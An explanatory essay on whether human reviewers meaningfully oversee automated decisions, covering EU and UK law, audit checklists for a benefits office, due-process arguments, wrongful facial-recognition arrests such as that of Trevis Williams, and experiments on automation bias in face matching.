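The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under Annex I, such as medical devices. Until the relevant date, an auditor can use Article 14 as a criterion but cannot find an organisation in breach of it.

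Technical standards should eventually explain what the duties mean in practice. Laux found that the international standards published by August 2023 gave no guidance on how to make oversight effective. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reported that the European bodies CEN and CENELEC and the international body ISO were still drafting theirs. Sterz and colleagues note that following a finished standard creates only a presumption of compliance, so a court may still have to examine whether the oversight was effective.

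Researchers have meanwhile written their own checks. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) converts Article 14 into items such as confirming that an operator can take manual control and that the system records its actions. Langer and colleagues see the appeal of checklists but warn that an organisation can pass one without effective oversight. An auditor can confirm that a stop button exists, or that staff have heard about automation bias, without learning whether anyone would notice an error. Testing reviewers would show whether they notice errors, but it is expensive and the results may not carry over to another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest, as one solution, using a checklist first and testing people where it leaves doubt.

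### Six questions for a benefits office

In a hypothetical office, software flags claims that it calculates are overpaid, and caseworkers decide whether to stop the payments. Eight caseworkers each spend six hours a day on reviews, and together they receive 720 flagged claims a day, which allows four minutes per claim. If it takes ten minutes to compare a claimant's payslips with the tax data, they can properly examine 288 claims a day, or 40%.

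| Question | Evidence wanted | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case: can a careful caseworker finish the check? | Staff hours, number of claims, and a timed check of ordinary files | The check takes ten minutes and the schedule allows four |
| Information on screen: can the caseworker see what the software relied on, and what might prove it wrong? | The auditor's own attempt to resolve real files with a caseworker's login | The screen shows a score but not the wages behind it |
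| Authority to override: does a rejection change what happens? | Written powers, and a dummy claim traced from rejection to payment | The payment stops anyway, or a manager routinely reverses rejections |
| Training: have caseworkers practised on the software's mistakes? | Course materials, and caseworkers' own accounts of when the software fails | Nobody can describe a typical error |
| Workload: can caseworkers stay attentive all day? | Shift lengths, breaks, backlogs and other duties | Caseworkers review similar claims for hours without a break |
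| Penalties for disagreeing: does an override cost the caseworker anything? | Targets, appraisals, and private interviews with people who often override | An override needs a report, while an approval needs one click |

The auditor should set the pass marks before the visit. Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and that an organisation can always argue afterwards that it chose the best possible one.

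The auditor is unlikely to be able to answer the question about penalties from documents alone, and so needs private interviews. The pressure that Polish managers put on advisers, for example, might not have appeared in any rulebook. Timing logs and override rates can supplement all six answers, but they record only what caseworkers did, not what the office made it possible for them to do.

The answers may also show that good practices conflict. Requiring a written reason for every override helps establish accountability, but it makes agreeing with the software the easier choice. The office could ask for a short reason for approvals too, although its caseworkers do not have the time.

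An auditor should also ask which claims reach the caseworkers. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which examines AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs go to reviewers. If the office sent only large claims to people and let the software decide the rest, it could do well on all six questions even though no person reviewed most claimants' cases.

### Meeting every condition and still missing errors

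An office may meet these conditions and still have caseworkers who miss errors. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience, even though they had relevant expertise, could see the scans and could disagree with the AI.

More information can even make decisions worse. In another experiment that EDPS cites, 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants for fictional patients became less accurate when they saw a wrong recommendation with an easily understood explanation. An auditor who counted that explanation as evidence of epistemic access would have been wrong.

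Other errors don't show up in the records a reviewer sees. If an employer has reported the wrong wages, the tax record, the software and the caseworker's screen will all show the same wrong figure. Even an attentive caseworker with plenty of time would find nothing wrong unless the claimant had a chance to explain.

Sterz and colleagues write that a reviewer is effective "if and only if" all four conditions hold, which makes the conditions sufficient as well as necessary. They can defend this claim because they define epistemic access as knowing enough to achieve the aim of the review. On that definition, a radiologist who accepted a wrong suggestion did not know enough, so one condition was missing. But then an auditor must find out whether reviewers catch errors before saying whether the condition holds. The auditor can check time, training and on-screen information in advance, but these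 only make success more likely. Gaube and colleagues avoid this difficulty by judging oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

Supporters of this view also risk explaining away every failure. The bail judges who did worse than the risk score had full authority to override it. A supporter could reply that their hearings were too short. That may be right, but some condition is nearly always imperfect. A fairer test would improve the conditions for some reviewers, chosen at random, and measure whether they then caught more errors than the other reviewers.

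Human review can help a claimant only if the caseworker has the power to change the outcome. Adequate time and training are less strictly necessary, since a hurried or badly trained caseworker will still catch some obvious errors, though probably not reliably.

The conditions are expensive to meet and hard to maintain. To give every flagged claim ten minutes, the office in the example would need 20 caseworkers instead of eight, or software that flagged fewer claims. Gaube and colleagues add that relying on AI can erode the expertise people need to oversee it. Caseworkers who only review the software's proposals may lose the ability to assess a claim from scratch, so an office that meets the conditions this year could fail to meet them in five years without changing anything.

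An auditor learns more from a failed condition than from one that is met. If caseworkers have four minutes for a check that takes ten, the auditor can report, without testing anyone, that most claimants are not getting a proper review. Even when caseworkers have the full ten minutes, the auditor still has to find out how many errors they catch.

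## The case that a person must be answerable for each decision

Supporters of the fifth view of the reviewer want someone to weigh each individual case, give reasons for the decision and answer for them. They argue that a benefits office could correct nearly all of its software's errors and still wrong a claimant if nobody there can tell her why her payment stopped or has to answer for stopping it. If an office gets 99% of 1,000 decisions right, it makes ten mistakes, and telling those ten people that the system is 99% accurate doesn't give them a reason for what happened or anything to argue with.

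### Notice and a hearing

In the United States, the government must follow due process before taking away a benefit to which someone is entitled. The person must normally receive notice of what the agency is doing and why, and a hearing before someone who can change the outcome. Citron (2008) argued in *Technological Due Process* that automation weakens both protections. An agency can't explain its decision if its computer system keeps no record of the rules and facts behind it, and the officials who hold hearings tend to assume that the computer is right.

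Her main example was Colorado, where programmers had written more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. One rule denied treatment to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that appeared in neither federal nor state law, so a caseworker who followed the system was enforcing a programmer's mistake.

Individual appeals are a poor way to find software faults, because American courts decide how much procedure to require partly by weighing its cost against the errors it would prevent. Hiring an expert to work out the software's logic might cost $50,000, which looks absurd in a dispute over $200 a month. If the same fault affects 5,000 claimants, the cost is $10 each. Citron therefore wanted agencies to search for faults themselves instead of leaving claimants to prove them. She also wanted systems to keep an audit trail for each decision, and hearing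 officers to explain in detail how far they had relied on the computer.

The people who hear appeals may need oversight too. Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, write that judicial review of automated benefit decisions had limited value because people strongly tend to defer to a computer's findings.

### Each case on its own merits

Due process guarantees a hearing, but a hearing is of little use if the person holding it only checks what usually happens in similar cases. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, uses "individual justice" for the idea that each case deserves to be assessed on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgement can serve it. Software trained on past claims treats a claimant who missed three appointments like others who missed three. A caseworker can ask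 her why, and may learn that she was in hospital.

One objection is that the caseworker generalises too. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that judgements about individuals rest on generalisations even when they don't appear to. The caseworker believes the claimant because hospital letters are usually genuine. But the caseworker can decide during the conversation which generalisations matter, which a fixed risk score can't do. That difference is shrinking, since a language model can also read the hospital letter and respond to a fact nobody had planned for. If it does this well, the remaining argument for the caseworker is mostly that a person, unlike a model, can answer for the decision.

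Individual justice can also make decisions inconsistent, because two caseworkers who each listen carefully may reach opposite decisions on the same facts. Supporters of statistical prediction want to remove this noise, but anyone who insists on individual judgement has to accept some of it.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. He notes that no jurisdiction has defined the right precisely, and he finds that none of the justifications he considers, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, supports a general right. He would usually prefer a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning that about 30% of the people given a 30% risk should turn out to do the thing predicted. This would protect claimants against bad software. But someone would still have to test the calibration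 and answer for it, and a claimant who was in hospital could lose her payment even if the score were perfectly calibrated.

The disagreement is sharper in policing, because American police need "probable cause" for a search or an arrest. Brennan-Marquez (2017), in *Plausible Cause*, imagines software that identifies a particular flat in New York City. The police ask a judge for a warrant to search it, and their only evidence is the tool's performance rate. Brennan-Marquez thinks this is not enough, however good the rate, because the police must be able to explain why the facts they observed suggest a crime, and a judge must be able to examine that explanation.

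Selbst (2017), in *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords*, replies that an explanation has to be tied to a question. If the judge wants to know how likely the flat is to contain drugs, a well-tested performance rate may be a better answer than an officer's hunch. But the rate can't explain why the police suspect this flat and not the one next door, because it is the same for every flat the software names.

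### Tracking and tracing

A person can be present for every decision without controlling any of them. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, discusses autonomous weapons and self-driving cars and sets two requirements for human control. *Tracking* means that the whole system, people and software together, responds to the moral reasons that matter in the situation. *Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and its possible effects, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

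A benefits system meets the tracking requirement if relevant facts, such as a hospital stay, affect its decisions as they should. An auditor can test this by adding such a fact to a copy of a file and seeing whether the decision changes. The auditor can then change an irrelevant fact, such as the claimant's nationality, and check that the decision stays the same.

Tracing fails if the programmers who understood the system have left, the managers never learned how it works, and the caseworkers see only a score. Blaming one of the caseworkers would only make that person the moral crumple zone, without fixing the failure.

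Responding to hardship and having a person who understands the system and answers for it are separate requirements, and a system can meet one without the other. Software might respond to hardship better than most caseworkers do, long after everyone who understood the software has left. A director might also understand the software and accept full responsibility for it, but keep it running even though it does not take hospital stays into account.

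Neither requirement means that a person has to decide each case. One designer or director could satisfy the tracing requirement for a million decisions. A claimant who wants someone to look at her file therefore needs Binns's argument as well.

### Reasons composed afterwards

People asked to justify a decision may give reasons that had nothing to do with it. In a Swedish experiment published in 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces, asked which face they found more attractive, and sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Many who missed a swap explained their choice by describing features of the face they had turned down. An operator who approves a face match without much thought could probably give a sincere and detailed explanation too.

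Reasons can also mislead by omission. Criminal Legal News warns that a police report may say that officers identified a vehicle "upon review of surveillance footage and subsequent investigation" without mentioning the software that picked it out. By the time the defence sees the file, the case may rest on evidence the police found later, and the defence cannot challenge the use of software it does not know about.

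Some police officers no longer write their own reports. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, notes that a police report is often the only official record of an incident, and that language models can now draft one from an audio recording. Henderson (2026), in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*, describes an Arizona judge who found no probable cause in a drink-driving case after learning that the arresting officer had used AI to prepare the report. A report prepared with AI can be accurate, but it is harder to know which statements the officer remembers and would defend under questioning. *How to Keep AI From Destroying Prosecution*, in The New Atlantis, argues that institutions lose the ability to justify their decisions when AI output replaces prosecutors' own work.

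Supporters can reply that a reason is useful even if it did not cause the decision, because it commits the person who gives it. If a caseworker writes that a claimant hid wages, the claimant can show that the wages belong to someone else, whereas without a written reason she would have to guess what to disprove. A stated reason also has to fit other cases. A caseworker who stops one claimant's payments because of three missed appointments will have to explain why another claimant who missed three kept her payments.

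It also helps to record reasons at the time of the decision. Since the Supreme Court decided *SEC v. Chenery* in 1943, American courts have judged an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave when it made it, not by better reasons offered later in court. An office can apply the same principle by having reviewers enter their reasons before the result takes effect, and by locking the entry. This prevents reviewers from rewriting their reasons after a complaint, but they can still approve first and think of a reason ten seconds later, so written reasons are better evidence of accountability than of how someone reached a decision.

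### Article 22 and the word "solely"

European law includes some of these ideas. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

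The test depends on the word "solely", so an organisation could try to escape it by adding a person's signature. European data protection regulators ruled this out in guidance adopted in 2018. For human involvement to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice extended the test in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, arguing that it merely supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have got a proper explanation from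 either company, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score and SCHUFA would not count as having made a decision.

So Article 22 can still apply when a person is involved at the end of the process. The court did not say how strongly a lender has to rely on a score for the article to apply, although the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. An auditor could measure this reliance by counting how often people with poor scores still get the loan.

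In February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court decided what an explanation has to contain. A company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that people can understand which of their data it used and how, and providing only a formula does not meet this requirement.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber employees had played little more than a symbolic part in closing several drivers' accounts. Uber's software had detected signs of fraud, and Uber said that trained employees had investigated before it closed the accounts. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, partly because Uber said that two employees had to agree to each closure. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown what qualifications the employees had, and that they had not spoken to the drivers.

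Both courts looked at much the same process, but the appeal court wanted proof that the employees had done more than follow it. The ruling shows that an employer who relies on human review may have to prove in court that the review was real. It does not show that the drivers were innocent of fraud, or that more careful employees would have kept them on.

### Meaningful human involvement in British law

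Britain moved away from the European rule when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. The Act's new rules on automated decisions have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Inside Privacy quotes the ICO's description of the change, "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

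The amended *Data Protection Act 2018* contains a version of these rules for the police. A decision counts as solely automated unless a person was meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Using biometric data to identify someone counts as sensitive processing, so a force may not base an arrest solely on a face match unless the person has explicitly consented or the law requires or authorises it.

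The *Data Protection Act 2018* also lets the police delay human involvement in some automated decisions. They can withhold the usual safeguards if, for example, informing someone would obstruct an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Someone therefore becomes answerable only after the decision has taken effect. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that define what counts as meaningful involvement in particular cases, so a future government could require more of reviewers or accept very little.

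Most of the detail on what reviewers must do comes from the regulator, the ICO. Its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, covers the general rules, and police forces have to consult a separate guide. The ICO published the draft on 31 March 2026 and closed the consultation on 29 May, and its website still presented the guidance as a draft in June. Inside Privacy reports that the draft requires reviewers to be actively involved, not just make a token check, and to have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.

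Under the draft, designing a system does not count as meaningful involvement in its decisions, because the design comes before any case. The ICO is stricter than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, whose tracing condition a designer can satisfy. That condition may identify the right person to answer for a faulty system, but that person has never seen the claimant's file.

Many organisations seem to overestimate how much their human reviewers contribute to decisions. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. According to Inside Privacy, many of them described their software as supporting human decisions, but the ICO often found no meaningful human involvement. The employers took part voluntarily, so they may have been more careful than most.

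### Why a human check was not enough in Bridges

A police force can involve people in every decision and still break the law. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition in Cardiff, and the Court of Appeal ruled largely in his favour in August 2020. He argued partly under the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The force had never tried to find out whether the software made more mistakes about women or people from ethnic minorities. The force pointed out that officers acted on an alert only if two people, at least one of them a police officer, agreed that the faces matched, and a lower court had found this reassuring.

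The Court of Appeal held that having a person check individual matches can't replace the equality duty, which concerns what a public body finds out and considers when it adopts and uses a system. The judges added that people make mistakes too, particularly when they identify faces, which is why English courts have long warned juries about eyewitnesses. The court did not find that the software was biased, but it held that the police force had failed in its duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out. The supplier had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, but this did not relieve the force of its duty.

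Two careful reviewers could have rejected every wrong match without noticing that most of the wrong matches involved Black women. There must therefore be people responsible for the system as well as people responsible for individual decisions, and they will probably not be the same people.

### The arrest of Trevis Williams

A wrongful arrest in New York illustrates how no one may be answerable even when people make every decision. On 10 February 2025 a delivery man exposed himself to a woman in a building in Manhattan. K97 FM's *Black Man Wrongfully Jailed After NYPD Facial Recognition Error* (2025) reports that she described a man about 5 feet 6 inches tall who weighed 160 pounds. In April, New York police (the NYPD) arrested Trevis Williams, who is 6 feet 2 and weighs 230 pounds. At the time of the offence he was driving from Connecticut to Brooklyn, according to the privacy group S.T.O.P.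 (2025), and location data put him 12 miles away.

The fullest account of the investigation is *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025) by the Legal Aid Society, whose lawyers represented Williams and want an inquiry into the NYPD. The lawyers write that a detective sent surveillance video to the Facial Identification Section, the unit that normally runs such searches. The unit found no match, and the detective recorded this. A few hours later she recorded a possible match and attributed it to the same unit, but the NYPD's case records show that it came from the Special Activities Unit, part of the Intelligence Division. The lawyers do not know which photographs that unit searched or how it found a match when the first unit could not.

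Anyone who read only the detective's second entry would have thought that the usual unit had identified Williams by the usual method. The earlier failure to find a match and the victim's description were both reasons for caution. Hell Gate's *Lawyers and Advocates Are Demanding an Investigation* reports that investigators nevertheless chose to put Williams in a photo lineup, and the victim picked him out. Like the man in the video, he was Black and had facial hair and braids, but she could not have seen from a photograph of his face that he was eight inches taller than the man she had described.

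Police could have checked her choice. They did not ask Amazon who had made the delivery, though Atlanta Black Star (2025) reports that the company said it would have cooperated. When Williams told detectives he was not the man, one replied, "Of course you're going to say that wasn't you." Police charged him the next day without checking his alibi with his employer, and he spent two days in jail. His lawyer says in *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* (The Chief) that prosecutors continued the case even after the defence told them it had evidence he had been elsewhere. They dropped the case in July.

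The NYPD told ABC7 that it "cannot and will never make an arrest solely using facial recognition technology" (*Man's wrongful arrest puts NYPD's use of facial recognition tech under scrutiny*). That was narrowly true in this case, because the victim had also identified Williams, but her choice was not independent of the software. In a brief for another wrongful arrest case, ACLU (2024) argued that an identification based solely on a face search is inherently suggestive. If the culprit's picture is not in the database, the search returns a lookalike, and a witness may honestly mistake the lookalike for the culprit.

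An invented example shows how much this weakens the evidence. Before the lineup, a suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and a witness picks a guilty suspect 80% of the time. If she picks an ordinary innocent suspect only 10% of the time, the chance that a suspect she picks is guilty is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom she would pick 60% of the time, the chance falls to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%, so the lineup adds very little to the face match.

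Police in Detroit and Indiana need other evidence, such as fingerprints or DNA, before they can put someone identified by facial recognition in a lineup. ZME Science reports that the NYPD has no such rule and does not track how often its searches lead to mistaken arrests. Legal Aid says it has seen seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in five years.

### Jacksonville, Fargo and the Kentucky ruling

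In other cases, the dispute is about what police told a judge. Officers in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, arrested a man named Dillon for allegedly trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports that he told them he had been more than 300 miles away. ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the warrant application left out the poor quality of the image, Dillon's denial and a search of licence plate records that did not place his vehicles in the county around that time. If the allegation is true, a judge approved the arrest without most of the information that cast doubt on Dillon's guilt.

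Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes a second man, "Nick", whom Jacksonville officers wrongly arrested. The mistake cost him $45,000 and led a court to separate him from his daughter. A judge ordered the police to expunge the case, but at least one police report survived.

In Fargo, North Dakota, responsibility passed between agencies. CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, reports in *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026) that another agency supplied the match and a Fargo detective used it to obtain a nationwide warrant. Police then arrested a woman in Tennessee, whom Techdirt's *How AI Can Lead To False Arrests & Wrongful Convictions* (2026) names as Angela Lipps. She is suing for $10 million, and the police deny that they broke the law. CaraComp also cites a *Washington Post* review of eight wrongful arrests, which found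 that police had skipped at least one basic investigative step in every case. Those cases came to light because they went wrong, so they can't show how often police skip such steps when the match is correct.

In November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith in Kentucky ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). A detective in the city of Florence had identified Alain Vizcay Osorio as a cheque fraud suspect, allegedly from a face match alone, and police had jailed him. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. The judge also saw "good reason" to think that the detective would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

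The ruling lets the lawsuit go ahead but does not decide what happened, and the detective denies wrongdoing. The ruling also refuses the detective, for now, the immunity that often protects American officials from such claims, so he may personally have to answer for the arrest. It might not have helped Williams, because the NYPD could say that the victim had corroborated the match. A court would then have to decide whether an identification that began with the software counts as corroboration.

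### Auditing decided cases

An auditor who held this view would sample decided cases and ask, for each one, who could have decided otherwise, what information they had, and what reason was recorded. The sample should include randomly chosen cases as well as complaints and reversals. It should also include decisions that followed the recommendation, since an auditor who looked only at overrides would see reviewers at their most active. Sixty random cases would probably be enough to find a common fault, though a rarer one would need a larger sample. If 5% of decisions had nobody answerable for them, the chance that none would appear among the sixty would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 5%.

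For each case, the auditor would reconstruct what was available at the time of the decision and leave out anything the organisation learned later. The answers to the questions for Williams's arrest are as follows.

| Decision | Who could have decided otherwise | Information available or easy to obtain | Recorded or stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| To name Williams as a possible match | Special Activities Unit | Video of the suspect and photographs from an unknown source | Unclear |
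| To put him in the lineup | The detective and her colleagues | The first unit's failure to find a match, and the victim's description | A face match, attributed to the wrong unit |
| To arrest and charge him | Police | His height and weight, his denial, his alibi and Amazon's delivery records | The victim's identification |
| To continue the case | Prosecutors | The defence's evidence that he was elsewhere | Unclear |

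The auditor would then interview the people in the second column separately and ask what would have changed their minds. If the detective says that a large difference in height would have, she has to explain why it did not. If each person says that they relied on the one before, as may have happened in Fargo, then nobody in the organisation judged the match. The auditor should also ask whether the named person could have refused in practice.

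If a reviewer could not have known about a fault, the auditor would look for someone further up who did know or should have, such as the manager who bought the software or the official responsible for testing it for bias. That person should be able to say what the system does badly and what they have done about it.

Making a person answerable for every minor decision would cost too much, so the organisation needs to settle in advance which decisions require it. The GDPR's test of legal or similarly significant effects is a reasonable place to start, and would cover arrests, dismissals and lost benefits. For those decisions, the auditor should report a failure whenever nobody could have decided otherwise, even if the decision was correct.

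## Do reviewers correct the software's errors?

A reviewer may be free to reject a wrong recommendation and still approve it. The main factual disagreement among the five views is about how often this happens. The number of overrides does not measure this, because a reviewer who rejected recommendations at random would also reject some wrong ones. Reviewers correct the software only if they accept right recommendations more often than wrong ones. Researchers have measured this difference in laboratories, where they know the right answer to every case. The evidence from workplaces, including police vans, a child abuse hotline and a courtroom, is less exact.

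### Choosing a face from a list

The Australian Passport Office uses software to look for applicants who already hold a passport under another name. The software compares an applicant's photograph with those of existing passport holders and lists the closest matches. An officer then decides whether any of them is the applicant. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, gave people 180 such lists, each with eight faces from a database of more than a million passport photographs. Half the lists contained an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds per list to pick a face or say that the applicant was not there.

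The 24 officers who check these lists in their ordinary work were right 48.1% of the time, about the same as a comparison group of 48 students and members of the public (47.6%). Seven specialist examiners, who compare faces in detail when colleagues suspect fraud, were right 69.1% of the time.

A single accuracy figure is a poor measure of a reviewer. The ordinary officers were right on fewer than half the lists. A reviewer who answered "not there" every time would have been right on half of them, but would never have caught a fraud.

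The examiners did better because they were less likely to pick the wrong person. They made 25% fewer errors than the others when the applicant was absent from the list, and chose a lookalike 20% less often when the applicant was present. They overlooked the applicant as often as everyone else. In a criminal investigation, their skill would mainly protect innocent people, because picking a lookalike can lead to a wrongful arrest.

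Practice alone did not produce this skill. Scores among the passport staff ranged from 20% to 85% and were unrelated to how long they had worked there. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them. They accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else, and in a separate comparison they did no better than students. A later study, *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, used the list task to work out which staff should do the reviewing. The examiners may have done well because of training, feedback from colleagues or natural ability, and the 2015 experiment cannot separate these.

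Nobody in the experiment worked without the software, so the low scores are not evidence of automation bias either. The scores were low because the task was hard. In an earlier experiment, people chose from ten faces that researchers had picked, with photographs taken minutes apart, and still made errors on 30% of the lists. The software made the task harder, because a search of a million photographs finds better lookalikes than a researcher can find by hand.

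Half the lists in the experiment contained a match, but by one estimate only 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. People tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, so White and colleagues think officers may do substantially worse on the job. Their results support the view that review works under certain conditions, as long as an auditor does not accept years of service as proof of skill.

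### The effect of being told that two faces match

A live facial recognition alert shows the operator two faces with the suggestion that they belong to the same person. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested whether such a suggestion changes people's judgements. They asked 376 paid volunteers to judge 12 difficult pairs of faces, half of them showing the same person. Some volunteers saw only the faces. The others also saw a label with each pair, supposedly from a computer or another person, that read "same person" or "different people". The researchers assigned the labels so that each pair had each label equally often. They left out 33 volunteers who failed a simple check with celebrity faces.

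| Label on the pair | Different people judged the same | Same person judged the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The labels could have had this effect in two ways. They could have distracted the volunteers from the faces, making them worse at telling people apart, or they could have changed how much resemblance the volunteers wanted to see before saying "same". Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such judgements, separates the two. If *H* is the share of true matches accepted, *F* the share of false ones accepted, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

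- sensitivity, the ability to tell the pairs apart, is *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- the criterion, or how much resemblance a person demands, is −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

Sensitivity was 1.24 under the label "same person" and 1.38 under "different people", a difference that could be due to chance. The criterion fell from 0.27 to 0.05. The volunteers could still see the differences between the faces, but they needed less resemblance to call two faces the same when the label was "same person". Telling operators to look harder may therefore do little to reduce this bias.

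Labels had almost the same effect whether they came from a computer or a stranger, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify a face than said they distrusted a computer's. This fits poorly with the usual idea of automation bias as deference to machines. It also matters wherever two people have to confirm a match, as the AI Act requires for some uses, because a second reviewer who sees the first one's verdict is not giving an independent opinion.

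The effect is modest. In the earlier example of a crowd of 100,000, the software raised 17 wrong alerts and 9 right ones. An operator who performed like these volunteers would accept about three of the wrong alerts with no suggestion of a match, and about four with one. The operator would still reject the other 13, along with two or three of the right alerts. This partly supports Macnish's hope that an operator can remove many of the software's false positives. But the volunteers worked on paper with no time limit, and did not have to decide before someone walked out of a camera's view.

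Other laboratory studies suggest that people rely more on the software when the task is harder. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that the software influenced people more when the faces wore masks. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports a similar effect when people had less time. It also describes an earlier experiment by Fysh and Bindemann, *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, in which the labels were right for 60% of pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the rest. People followed the wrong labels even after the researchers told them to ignore all labels.

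### Six deployments in London

London's Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition ten times between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray (2019) observed the last six for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*. Researchers sat with the operators in the control room and followed each alert until officers had checked the person's identity on the street. They left out four alerts, for reasons such as officers not yet being in position. The table gives the outcome of the other 42.

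| Deployment | Alerts | Rejected | Accepted, person lost in crowd | Stopped, wrong person | Stopped, right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, first | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Stratford, second | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Soho, first | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Soho, second | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Romford, first | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Romford, second | 15 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 42 | 16 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

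Operators accepted the first seven alerts in the table, six of which were wrong, but became more sceptical later. If all 16 rejected alerts were wrong, police rejected 16 of the 30 wrong alerts whose outcome is known, or about half. That is the most generous estimate, because nobody checked the identity of the people behind the rejected alerts. At Romford, operators rejected a correct match, but officers on the street acted on it anyway and the person turned out to be wanted.

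Some of the errors operators caught were easy to see. The software had twice matched someone to a person of the other sex, and once to someone of a different ethnicity. Operators rejected several other matches after comparing ages. A lookalike of the right age and sex was harder to reject, and operators had little time to study the two faces. At Stratford the officers stood so close to the cameras that a matched person walked past them within a few seconds of the alert. In Soho the radio and tablets failed, so the operator ran out of the van after someone who proved to be the wrong person. Police looked at the two photographs later and saw important differences.

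Police practice also favoured stopping people. Operators sometimes radioed a description to officers on the street while still deciding, and the officers tried to stop the person every time. At Romford the agreed approach was to intervene whenever the operators disagreed. Fussey and Murray call this a "presumption to intervene". Officers were told at briefings never to treat an alert as proof of identity, but at one briefing an officer said that the system was "100% effective" at finding people on the watchlist.

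The final deployment added a second reviewer, but this did not help much. Officers on the street had phone-sized devices that received alerts at the same time as the control room and also displayed matches below the software's threshold. These officers made the decisive choice in five stops, two of them right and three wrong. In one of the wrong stops, five plain-clothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old boy in school uniform and led him by the wrists into a side street. The control room judged the match not credible, but by then the officers had already stopped him.

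A higher alert threshold might have prevented more mistakes than the operators did. The software's scores run from 0 to 1, and the police had set the threshold at 0.55. In the four deployments for which the report lists scores, all nine wrong stops came from alerts scoring 0.60 or less. A threshold of 0.62 would have prevented them all, but police would also have missed four of the eight people they correctly identified. That threshold is chosen with hindsight and based on very few cases. Still, the results support the case for statistical prediction, whose supporters would ask whether adjusting the software works better than adding a reviewer.

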